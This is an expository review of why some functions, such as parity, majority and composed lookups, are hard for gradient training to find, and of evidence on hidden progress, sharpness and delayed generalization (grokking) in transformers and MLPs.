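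They also doubt that typical image and sound tasks resemble parity. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network already responds somewhat to that pixel, and training can build on that response. A sensible approval policy probably contains similar simple correlations. For instance, requests that mention payments may need approval more often than others, even if the full rule is complicated.

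### A disputed bound for majority

If the label is the majority of 50 hidden bits among 100, each of those 50 bits agrees with the label about 56% of the time, while each of the other bits agrees 50% of the time. One query per bit, with a tolerance of 0.05, is therefore enough to identify the hidden set.

In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless claim that gradient methods cannot learn the majority of an unknown subset containing a fixed share of the input bits. They state that the average squared error stays close to 1 even after polynomially many gradient queries. The claim is wrong as stated. When half of the bits are relevant, predicting one half times the majority of all the bits gives an error of about 0.75 without any queries.

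The mistake is in a lemma about how often different hidden sets give the same label. According to the lemma, almost exactly half of the possible sets give each label if the input has enough bits of both kinds. But if 55 of 100 bits are +1 and 45 are −1, nearly nine in ten sets of 50 bits give the label +1. The paper is therefore no evidence that majority is search-hard. Even a correct bound of this type would not conflict with Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, because their small transformers learned the majority of all the bits, with no hidden set to find.

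### Easier examples for a chain of lookups

Composition, like parity, can lack partial solutions for gradient descent to build on. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, give an everyday example of composition. A model is given a text stating that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked which day John plays. To answer, it must combine the text with a fact stored in its weights, that quarterback is a position in football.

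The formal task alternates k lookups in tables from the prompt with k lookups in hidden tables that the model must learn. Each table is a permutation of N items. A transformer without a causal mask can express the whole chain with log<sub>2</sub> k + 1 layers, or five layers for k = 16. The first layer learns the single lookups, and each later layer joins two stretches of the chain into one twice as long.

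If every training example requires the full chain, an SQ learner needs either a number of queries that grows exponentially with k or a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with k. Yet the number of examples needed, in principle, to determine the hidden tables grows only about as fast as kN. As with parity, knowing most of the hidden tables barely helps predict the final answer.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding shorter chains to the training data lets gradient descent learn the task from polynomially many examples. Developers can present the lengths in order of difficulty or mix them from the start. In a mixture, the layers still learn in order. An untrained layer attends equally to everything and passes on the same average for every input, so the next layer receives no useful gradient until the one before it has learned. The lower bound still holds, because it applies only to training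 on full-length chains.

The positive proof applies to a simplified transformer with some of its matrices fixed in advance, but Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with the Adam optimizer. It learned chains with k = 4 from 100,000 examples that mixed k = 1, 2 and 4. A second transformer trained only on chains with k = 4 did not learn them. A finite run like this cannot show whether a behaviour is hard for training to find or just slow to learn, but, like the proof, it suggests adding shorter chains to the training data as the first remedy to try.

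### Supervising the intermediate steps

A written chain of thought gives a developer another place to supply feedback. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024), the model computes the parity of the hidden bits by combining smaller parities, and the training data include the correct intermediate results. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a one-layer transformer trained this way learns the parity of k bits among n from a number of examples polynomial in both k and n.

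Intermediate labels make the search much smaller. Suppose 16 of 100 bits matter. Without the labels, there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> candidate sets, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the SQ minimum is about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> queries. With them, a chain that multiplies two values at a time has 15 steps. The last step has the most options, 6,441 possible pairs drawn from the 100 input bits and 14 earlier results. Each step has its own label, so each choice can be checked even if another is wrong.

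The gain comes from the labels as well as from the extra computation. A developer can supply these labels only if they already know the relevant bits, or at least the correct intermediate results. For the approval rule, this would mean showing the assistant how each decision follows from the conditions, not only whether to ask.

Parity is easier to learn when it covers every bit, because the model has no hidden set to discover. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer with a chain of thought to compute the parity of a whole string. It also gives a way to obtain parity without training on it. The transformer first learns a simpler task, which amounts to comparing the first and last symbols of a string, and then computes parity by applying that comparison repeatedly and feeding each result back in.

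### Rewards that depend only on the final answer

Developers often have no labels for intermediate steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a chain of thought and an automatic check scores only the final answer. Training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Several analyses from 2026 examine when these rewards provide a usable training signal.

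*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) defines the task-advantage ratio for a given choice at one step as the chance of a correct final answer when the model makes that choice, divided by the chance when it does not. Training reinforces the choice if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1.

For parity, the ratio is barely above 1. Suppose a model goes through the 40 conditions of the approval rule and decides at random whether to count each one. If it makes any mistake, its final answer is right half the time. A correct decision about one condition therefore helps only if the other 39 are also correct, which has probability 1/2<sup>39</sup>, so that decision raises the chance of a right final answer from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2<sup>40</sup>. Detecting a difference this small by averaging would take more than 10<sup>23</sup>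 attempts.

Barzilai and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, because a wrong step in ordinary reasoning usually lowers the chance of a correct answer. They prove that if each correct step gives a clear advantage, the number of training iterations needed grows only about as fast as the square of the chain's length. The bound also depends on how often the starting model makes the right choices.

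Rewards can also lead training to the wrong solution. In another of their examples, the model twice chooses between A and B. Choosing A both times always passes the check, choosing B both times passes for half of the prompts, and mixed choices never pass. Let p be the model's initial probability of choosing A each time. Starting with A then succeeds with probability p, and starting with B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, so the reward favours A only if p is above 1/3. Below that, training converges on B and the success rate stays at 50%. The model can express the perfect solution, but more training of the same kind only makes it more likely to choose B.

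*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares final-answer rewards with supervision of each step. A one-layer transformer has to apply a sequence of operations to a starting state. It can already apply a single operation, but training must teach its attention to select the next one. Final-answer rewards are enough for short sequences. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small in sequence length, because nearly all rewards come from lucky guesses that do not depend on where the model attends. Supervised training with the correct state at every step still succeeds well beyond that length.

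Mixing sequence lengths can restore the signal for final-answer rewards too. If each length is only a few times the one before, progress on one length soon produces rewards on the next. With larger gaps, reward on the longer sequences stays near zero for long periods, then rises suddenly. Huang and colleagues prove that training on such a mixture still succeeds in polynomial time, so the model is learning slowly during those periods. Training on long sequences alone, by contrast, provides almost no gradient to start from.

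Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, reach a similar conclusion for a model trained to follow links to the end of a chain. If every training example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. If enough examples start near the end, the model learns in polynomial time and can then follow longer chains.

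Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on arithmetic problems of 15 levels of difficulty. Training only on the hardest level gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that level. Training on all 15 levels gave 96.2%, and training on only the first 10, which excluded the hardest problems, gave 91.6%. In a separate comparison with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of hardest problems, including easy problems still improved accuracy substantially. The loss had levelled off in the run on the hardest problems alone, which they take as a sign that the run was not too short. Whether or not they are right, the 96.2% accuracy shows that the architecture could express a much better solution than that run found.

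### A robust classifier that is hard to find

The SQ result closest to a safety problem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable to them. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may be computationally infeasible even with enough data, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Computational infeasibility would be a form of search-hardness.

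In one construction, an efficient learner can find a simple linear rule that separates two classes of inputs, but small changes to the inputs defeat this rule. A robust classifier also exists, and polynomially many examples contain enough information to identify it. However, an SQ learner provably needs exponentially many queries to find any classifier that withstands even small changes. This holds even if the tolerance is exponentially small, which would make the answers more accurate than averages over any batch of practical size.

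In the proof, the robust difference between the classes lies in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. In all other directions, the inputs follow a bell curve. Along the hidden directions, the two classes are well separated, but many of their simple averages match those of a bell curve. A query therefore detects almost nothing unless it happens to test nearly the right directions.

Bubeck and colleagues also give evidence that a shortage of data is not the general explanation. If a finite list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find one nearly as robust grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Their method tests every candidate against all allowed changes to the examples, which may take exponential time.

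The hardness proof covers only SQ learners, so another algorithm might succeed, as Gaussian elimination does for parity. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn the robust classifier for a related task, even though that classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

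The proofs concern constructed tasks, and they do not show that robust image recognition or robust refusal of harmful requests is equally hard. They show that training can be unable to find a robust solution even when one exists, data is plentiful and performance on ordinary inputs is good. In 2018, the best undefended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were right over 95% of the time on unchanged images, while the best defended classifier was right less than half the time under very small adversarial changes. A gap like that could arise because no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier, or because researchers had yet to improve their defences.

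## Experiments on learning parity

Experiments are needed to show how close ordinary training gets to the minimum set by the lower bounds, and what a developer would see during training. Parity is a good test because experimenters know the right answer and can choose networks that can express it. If such a network fails despite plentiful data, the reason is that training hasn't found the solution.

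### Finding a few relevant bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute the parity of k hidden bits among n random bits, with n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4. Every training step used fresh examples, so memorising them would not have helped.

The networks included multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with 10, 100 or 1,000 units, arranged in plain layers without attention. Others were transformers, single units with a zigzag or wave-shaped response, and "PolyNets", which multiply k weighted sums of the bits. Barak and colleagues also varied the loss, the type of random starting weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024 examples. They ran each combination 25 times at each of four learning rates. They counted a combination as a success if, at one or more of these rates, at least 20% of the runs classified 8,192 test examples perfectly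 within 100,000 steps.

For 15 network designs, every combination succeeded. The transformers, trained with Adam, succeeded only with batches of at least 16 examples. The same was true of MLPs with k units, the fewest that can represent the parity. The criterion for success is lenient, since a combination could meet it even if 20 of its 25 runs failed. But with large enough batches, the 15 designs succeeded very reliably.

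The number of training steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. If the exponent were k itself, going from 10 bits to 30 would multiply the steps by 9 for k = 2 and by 81 for k = 4. The SQ bound requires this kind of growth, so on these small problems ordinary training did nearly as well as any learner working from averages can. Networks also learned when some labels were wrong, which is evidence that they were not using Gaussian elimination.

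The power law's exponent increased at larger n, so a developer who extrapolated from small problems would underestimate how much training large ones need. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights drift away from their starting values before training has used enough examples to identify the bits that matter.

### Progress that the loss does not show

In most of the designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero. Barak and colleagues made a million runs, and none finished much earlier than the median. This suggests that training was not a blind search, although the error curve resembles one, because a blind search would sometimes succeed early. With three relevant bits among 30, there are 4,060 candidate sets, so if each step tested one at random, about 246 runs in a million would succeed on the first step. Runs with the same starting weights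 but different examples also took similar times, so the starting weights largely determined how long training took.

The explanation is that training pushes the relevant weights slightly but consistently. The simplest case is a single unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Each bit is written as +1 or −1, so the label is the product of the relevant bits, and all weights start at 1. If the loss is lower when the output agrees with the label, the slope of the loss for each weight depends on the average of the label times that weight's bit, taken only over inputs where most bits are +1.

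Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The majority of all the bits correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights have steeper slopes. With 31 bits, 4 of them relevant, the slopes are about 0.0025 for relevant weights and 0.0003 for irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

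A batch of 100 examples gives slopes with random errors of about 0.07, roughly 30 times the gap, so a single step gives almost no information about which weights are relevant. Over many steps, the random errors partly cancel, and the distance they move a weight grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent slope moves it in proportion to the number of steps. The relevant weights therefore eventually move further than the others, and the loss starts to fall only after that.

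One hidden progress measure is the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. In successful runs it rose steadily while the loss stayed flat, and it looked clearly different when the networks trained on random noise.

A simplified PolyNet shows why the final drop is so sudden. It splits the input bits into k groups with one relevant bit each, and its output is the product of one weighted sum per group. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If k = 4 and all four start at 1, a weight of size v grows at rate v³. The weights then grow without limit in a finite time, and 99% of that time passes before they reach 10. Until the relevant weights stand out from the rest, the irrelevant bits obscure the answer. Barak and colleagues proved that, when k is at least 3, the share of the run spent with an error of 49% or more approaches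 100% as n grows.

Their proof for MLPs requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches that grow like n<sup>k</sup>, but training also worked in their experiments with other starting weights and even with one example per step. Direct calculations on 15-bit inputs gave gaps of similar size for the other starting weights, so the same mechanism probably operates there.

A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show whether a network is making hidden progress or cannot learn the behaviour, since a network trained on noise can produce the same curve. Telling the two apart takes another measurement, such as how far the weights have moved. This works for a single parity because the network has nothing else to learn, but in a language model, learning many other behaviours moves the weights at the same time.

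Averaging over behaviours can also hide a plateau. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes training on many sparse parities at once. The loss on each parity fell sharply at its own time, but the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the median fall for a single parity. A developer who watched only the average would see smooth improvement while the network was still guessing on some of the tasks. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites proofs that hidden progress also occurs in networks that learn to imitate another network.

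Barak and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 3 million units on parities of three bits among 30, 40 or 50, and training times levelled off as width increased. If training were a blind search, a network with a thousand times as many units should finish far sooner. The main benefit of extra width was that fewer runs took exceptionally long.

### Sensitivity and the parity of a whole input

When the parity depends on every bit, there is no hidden set to find, so the counting argument behind the SQ bound gives no minimum. Constructions by Chiang and Cholak and by Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that transformers can express this function, but transformers regularly fail to learn it on long inputs.

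Average sensitivity, which ruled out one-layer solutions, may also explain the results here. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. For parity, this number is the same on every input, but majority is sensitive only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. The table compares four functions of 101 bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
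|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 101 | None |
| Parity of 5 of the bits | 5 | None |
| First bit | 1 | None |
| Majority | About 8 | About 84% |

As inputs get longer, the average sensitivity of majority grows only with the square root of their length.

### Solutions that a small change destroys

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect sensitivity to the sharpness of a solution. They measure sharpness by making small random changes to all the weights and averaging the squared change in the network's output. They prove that, for a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 and −1 on very long inputs, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that shrinks as the width grows.

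This ratio approaches zero for majority and the first bit. It is 1 for parity, and a network that always answered 0 would have an average squared error of 1. So for any change to the weights, however small, there is an input length at which it typically ruins a parity solution.

This happens because attention averages over positions, so each bit of a long input has little influence. For the output to flip whenever any single bit flips, the network needs very large weights or strong amplification by layer normalization. Layer normalization divides a position's numbers by their standard deviation, so it amplifies them strongly only when the standard deviation is close to zero. A random change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from zero, which removes most of the amplification.

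Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts per length. The sharpness of parity solutions rose steadily with length. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for three other functions: majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. They discarded runs that did not learn the function, so these measurements describe only successful runs and don't show how often training succeeded.

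Hahn and Rofin report 39 runs that learned full parity on 25-bit inputs, with the loss dropping suddenly just as the sharpness rose steeply. Training can therefore sometimes find a sharp solution at that length. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss around a solution but not how gradient descent moves towards it. It also applies only to very long inputs and to transformers without a causal mask.

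Sharpness also matters for off-distribution behaviour. A transformer trained on short inputs may end up with weights very close to a solution that works at every length. For parity, even a tiny error in the weights causes failures once the inputs are long enough. More training on short inputs could shrink the error, but unless it removes the error completely, the transformer will still fail at some greater length.

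Transformers trained on only some of a function's inputs also tend to learn a less sensitive function. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of 10 bits. Across all inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when there were few training examples. New transformers trained on all the outputs of the learned functions also found flatter solutions than transformers trained on the originals. If this tendency carries over to the approval example, it would favour the simpler rule, with sensitivity 1, over the approval rule, with sensitivity 5.

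A chain of thought that records the running parity after each bit removes the problem, because each step then has low sensitivity. Transformers trained this way had low sharpness even on inputs of around 300 bits.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses sharpness to derive an upper limit on error on new inputs. For parity, this limit grows exponentially with input length without a chain of thought but only linearly with one. A growing upper limit does not prove that the error itself grows. The result also assumes that the learner finds a solution at least as flat as one Lintilhac and Shaikh constructed by hand, with weights no larger overall.

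The sensitivity theory also applies only to functions of bits whose inputs are all equally likely, as Altabaa and colleagues point out. Real requests to an assistant are far from equally likely, so sensitivity may be high over all possible requests without being high over the ones the assistant receives.

### What "unlearnable" means at a fixed length

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues count the inputs with sensitivity zero instead of averaging sensitivity over all inputs. They prove that if a transformer's weights are drawn at random from a bounded range, then with probability 1 the network has many inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length.

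This is a real bias of transformers, because a function chosen completely at random has only about a 63% chance of having at least one such input.

If a function has too few inputs of sensitivity zero, the weights that compute it on arbitrarily long inputs with a fixed margin form a set of measure zero, so a random draw has zero probability of picking them. A fixed margin means that the output stays at least a set distance from the boundary between the two answers. Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable".

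They apply this label to full parity, sparse parities and the function that copies the first bit. Yet their own transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, and Barak and colleagues' transformers learned parities of up to four bits among 30. Kövér and colleagues stress that these results do not contradict their theorem, which concerns sufficiently long inputs that may be longer than any used in practice.

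At a fixed input length, the suitable weights can have positive measure, although it may be tiny. Suppose a transformer answers every 30-bit input correctly by some margin. There are finitely many such inputs, and the outputs change continuously with the weights, so any small enough change to the weights leaves every answer correct. The measure falls to zero only when the same weights have to work for arbitrarily long inputs.

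The theorem also can't be applied to short inputs. For a network with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, a language model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, it implies that at least about N<sup>59</sup> of the N-bit inputs have sensitivity zero. Below about 535 bits, that is more than the total number of inputs, 2<sup>N</sup>, so this bound can't hold. The theorem doesn't give the length at which it starts to hold.

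Even if the solutions for long inputs had measure zero, training could still find them, because it does not draw weights at random. Gradient descent can fit a straight line to points by approaching a single best slope, which a random draw would have no chance of hitting. Kövér and colleagues argue that the starting distribution still matters, because in Bayesian inference, where a learner updates probabilities as data arrive, a set that starts with probability zero stays at zero. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference.

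Kövér and colleagues prove their main theorem without the small stabilising constant in layer normalization. With the constant, they prove a stronger limit. If the weights are bounded and the margin is fixed, a transformer can compute a function on arbitrarily long inputs only if the function gives every input the same answer. In practice, transformers include this constant and still learn majority, so the limit must apply only at lengths beyond those at which they succeed. Better training could not overcome this limit, because it is also a limit on what transformers can express.

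The experiments are more informative about practical input lengths. Transformers with random weights had low sensitivity on most inputs under four common ways of choosing the weights. After training, the sensitivities were close to the correct values for the first bit and majority, but not for full parity. Together with Hahn and Rofin's results, this is good evidence that full parity gets harder for transformers as inputs grow. It does not show that a particular transformer could never learn parity on, say, 40 bits.

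### Flat saddles without bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning can be hard even without bad local minima, so training that fails on parity may not be stuck in one. A bad local minimum is a setting of the weights that is not the best but where every small change makes the loss worse or leaves it the same.

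They study tree tensor networks, which are simpler than ordinary neural networks. Small groups of inputs feed into nodes at the bottom of a tree, and each node passes its result up to the next. A node's output is a linear function of each input when the others are held fixed. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each input at most once, including parity. The SQ bound for hidden parities therefore applies to them as it does to neural networks.

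Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum is a perfect solution if its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Training in infinitely small steps preserves this condition on the weights if it holds at the start. Even where it does not hold, some path leads from any imperfect network to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing. These results assume that the network can express the target exactly.

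But such a path can be almost flat. For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every entry in every node is 1/2. They describe parity as "halfway" learned there, though the network gives odd and even equal weight on every input and so does no better than guessing. The point is a saddle, where the slope is zero but some directions lead down.

Moving a distance r from an ordinary saddle can lower the loss by an amount proportional to r². Close to this saddle, the same move lowers the loss by at most a constant times r<sup>n/2+1</sup>, where n is the number of bits. For 32 bits and r = 0.1, r² is 0.01 and r<sup>n/2+1</sup> is 10<sup>−17</sup>, before multiplying by the constants.

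The tree's structure explains the exponent. Each of the n/2 bottom nodes reads two bits, and the output can't correlate with the full parity until all of them respond to their bits. Near the saddle, any improvement therefore contains a product of at least n/2 small changes. Barak and colleagues' simplified PolyNet starts slowly for a similar reason: its weights grow at a rate set by a product of other weights.

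This makes it plausible that a search-hard behaviour would look like very slow training, even without bad minima. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training spends a long time near this saddle, and a run that starts elsewhere may never approach it. Their result still weakens the common inference that training will succeed in a reasonable time if there are no bad minima.

### MLPs and transformers on noisy parities

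*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared MLPs and transformers on parities in which about half the bits were relevant. In some experiments, the labels agreed with the parity only 60% to 90% of the time. The transformers did better with these noisy labels, which the MLPs often memorised. With less noise, the MLPs were better at learning parities over many bits, especially when there was more data.

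The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting).

The kind of noise matters too. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies noise in the input bits rather than the labels. In its experiments, transformers learned some functions but not others, while LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, generally failed. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their bias toward low-sensitivity functions. It also calls their success on sparse parity "somewhat deceptive" as evidence of robustness to noise.

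Paren also tested whether networks would use a parity that was hard to learn but always right. The data contained five small parities that each matched the label 60% of the time and one larger parity that always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both MLPs and transformers reached about 99.9% accuracy but mostly failed to use the reliable parity once it covered 10 or more bits. With fresh examples at every step, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse. A preference for simple functions does not help when the available simple functions predict poorly and the network can't memorise the examples.

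Paren's noise-free experiments separate slow training from a shortage of data. The task had 18 bits, 9 of which determined the answer. One set of transformers trained for 10,000 steps regardless of the number of examples. Another set trained for more steps when there were more examples, so that each example appeared about 320 times.

| Training examples | Training accuracy after 10,000 steps | Test accuracy after 10,000 steps | Steps with scaled budget | Training accuracy with scaled budget | Test accuracy with scaled budget |
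|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 3,000 | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 10,000 | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 30,000 | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples, the transformers' accuracy was still at chance after 10,000 steps, even on the training examples. Ten times as many steps gave perfect accuracy on both training and test examples, so the transformers could compute the function but were slow to learn it. A developer who stopped at 10,000 steps might have concluded that they could not compute it. With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, they fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored barely above chance on the test, so the data had not led them to the right function. The two runs with 8,000 examples had the same number of steps but differed by about five percentage points in test accuracy,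 so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

Some networks that fitted the examples also learned the rule. On 16 bits, both kinds of network learned the parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, although many other functions fitted those examples equally well.

The results for 22 bits are harder to interpret. With 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, the transformers reached 77.1% accuracy on the training examples and 70.2% on the test examples. They had clearly learned something, but these runs do not show whether a practical extension of the training would have been enough. The number of candidate sets is not a major obstacle in itself, since there are only 705,432, about as many as there are versions of the approval rule.

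The transformers learned more slowly from more varied data, even when each example appeared equally often. With 22 bits and 24,000 examples, they reached 90.4% training accuracy in a tenth of the steps, but only 59.7% test accuracy. Paren suggests that varied data may make the useful part of the gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but did not test this. Starting with less data helped. Among the schedules Paren tried with 80,000 examples, the best used only a tenth of them for the first 90% of training and all of them for the rest.

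## Studies of delayed generalization

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted all its training examples. It is the best-known reason to keep training a model whose behaviour has not spread to new inputs. A network that groks sees the same examples repeatedly, whereas in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments the network kept getting fresh examples and its progress still stayed hidden.

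### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

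The network trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on these held-out entries rose between step 100 and about step 100,000. A developer who stopped at step 10,000 would have seen a network that had memorised its examples and was getting worse on the rest, although it could both express the rule and learn it.

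The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On another table, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Over five points, that compounds to a five- to eightfold increase.

On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized and only memorized its examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. A network that can store 95% of a table can almost certainly store the rest, so the failure is unlikely to come from a limit on what the network could express. But these runs lasted 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as the division run took, so they cannot show whether the network would have generalized with more training.

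### Inside the network during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer performs addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these pairs but generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 steps.

The trained network adds two numbers by turning each into an angle and adding the angles. Sums wrap round automatically because 113 equal steps lead back to the starting point. The network does this at five different frequencies and picks the answer that best fits all five. Removing these frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

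Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the five frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only those five, so it shows how well the network does without the algorithm. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised its examples and then gradually built the rotation algorithm. The jump came last, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. (Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so weights survive only if the gradient keeps restoring them.)

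A developer deciding whether to wait can rarely use such measures. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If the behaviour has not appeared yet, there is no finished mechanism to analyse.

### Why the delay occurs

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, parts of a network that each carry out a computation. The memorizing circuit forms first, but it stores every answer separately, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly, but the size of the weights it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. If the training set is large enough, the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one, so weight decay, which penalizes large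 weights, gradually shifts the network towards it.

This account also predicted that a network that has already grokked could stop generalizing if it continued training on a much smaller set of examples, because memorising would become more efficient again. The paper's experiments confirmed this "ungrokking", which set in around the dataset size at which the two circuits were equally efficient. More training therefore moves a network towards whichever solution is more efficient on the current data, even if the network loses the wanted behaviour.

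Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. At first, the network behaves like a linear model, combining the features its random starting weights provide and barely changing those features. This "lazy" learning can be enough to fit the training examples. Later, in the "rich" regime, the network learns new features that suit the task. On this account, grokking requires starting features that suit the task badly, lazy learning at the start, and a training set large enough for the network to generalize eventually but small enough that training and test loss don't fall together.

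The two accounts are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training that quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards a rich one, with weight decay triggering or accelerating the drift. This may help explain why Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, while Power and colleagues found it in a million-step division run without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000 steps, which may have been too few to see the slower drift that occurs without weight decay.

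Changing the training setup can also remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on mathematical tables. According to *Position* (2025), scaling down the starting weights or the network's output makes the network learn features from the beginning and removes the delay. A developer who suspects grokking could therefore try a short run with smaller starting weights before committing to a very long one.

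The delay alone reveals little about what is happening in the network. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) shows that the delay can occur without weight decay in a linear model, which has no layers or circuits to reorganise. In this model, all the examples affect the boundary between two classes at first, but later only those closest to it do. If the classes are unequal in size, the boundary can drift away from its best position and return very slowly.

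### Predicting the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the number of steps between fitting the training examples and generalizing:

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V<sub>mem</sub> / V<sub>post</sub>)

V is the sum of the squares of all the weights. V<sub>mem</sub> is its value when the network has memorised the examples, and V<sub>post</sub> is its value after generalization. γ is the fraction by which V shrinks at each step. They put this at no less than the learning rate times the weight decay. The formula has a logarithm because V shrinks by a roughly constant fraction per step. If γ is 0.0014 and V must fall to a sixth of its value, the formula gives about 1,280 steps. The proof determines the delay only up to a constant factor.

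In ten runs on addition modulo 97, the formula predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured average was 1,000. Truong and colleagues then varied the weight decay, with ten runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
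| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

In the middle of the range, stronger weight decay shortened the delay roughly as the formula predicts. At the top, it was so strong that it interfered with memorising the examples. Truong and colleagues also list the two weakest settings as a regime without grokking, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, which was probably too short. By their own formula, the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, so a setting of 0.01 would need more than 100,000 steps.

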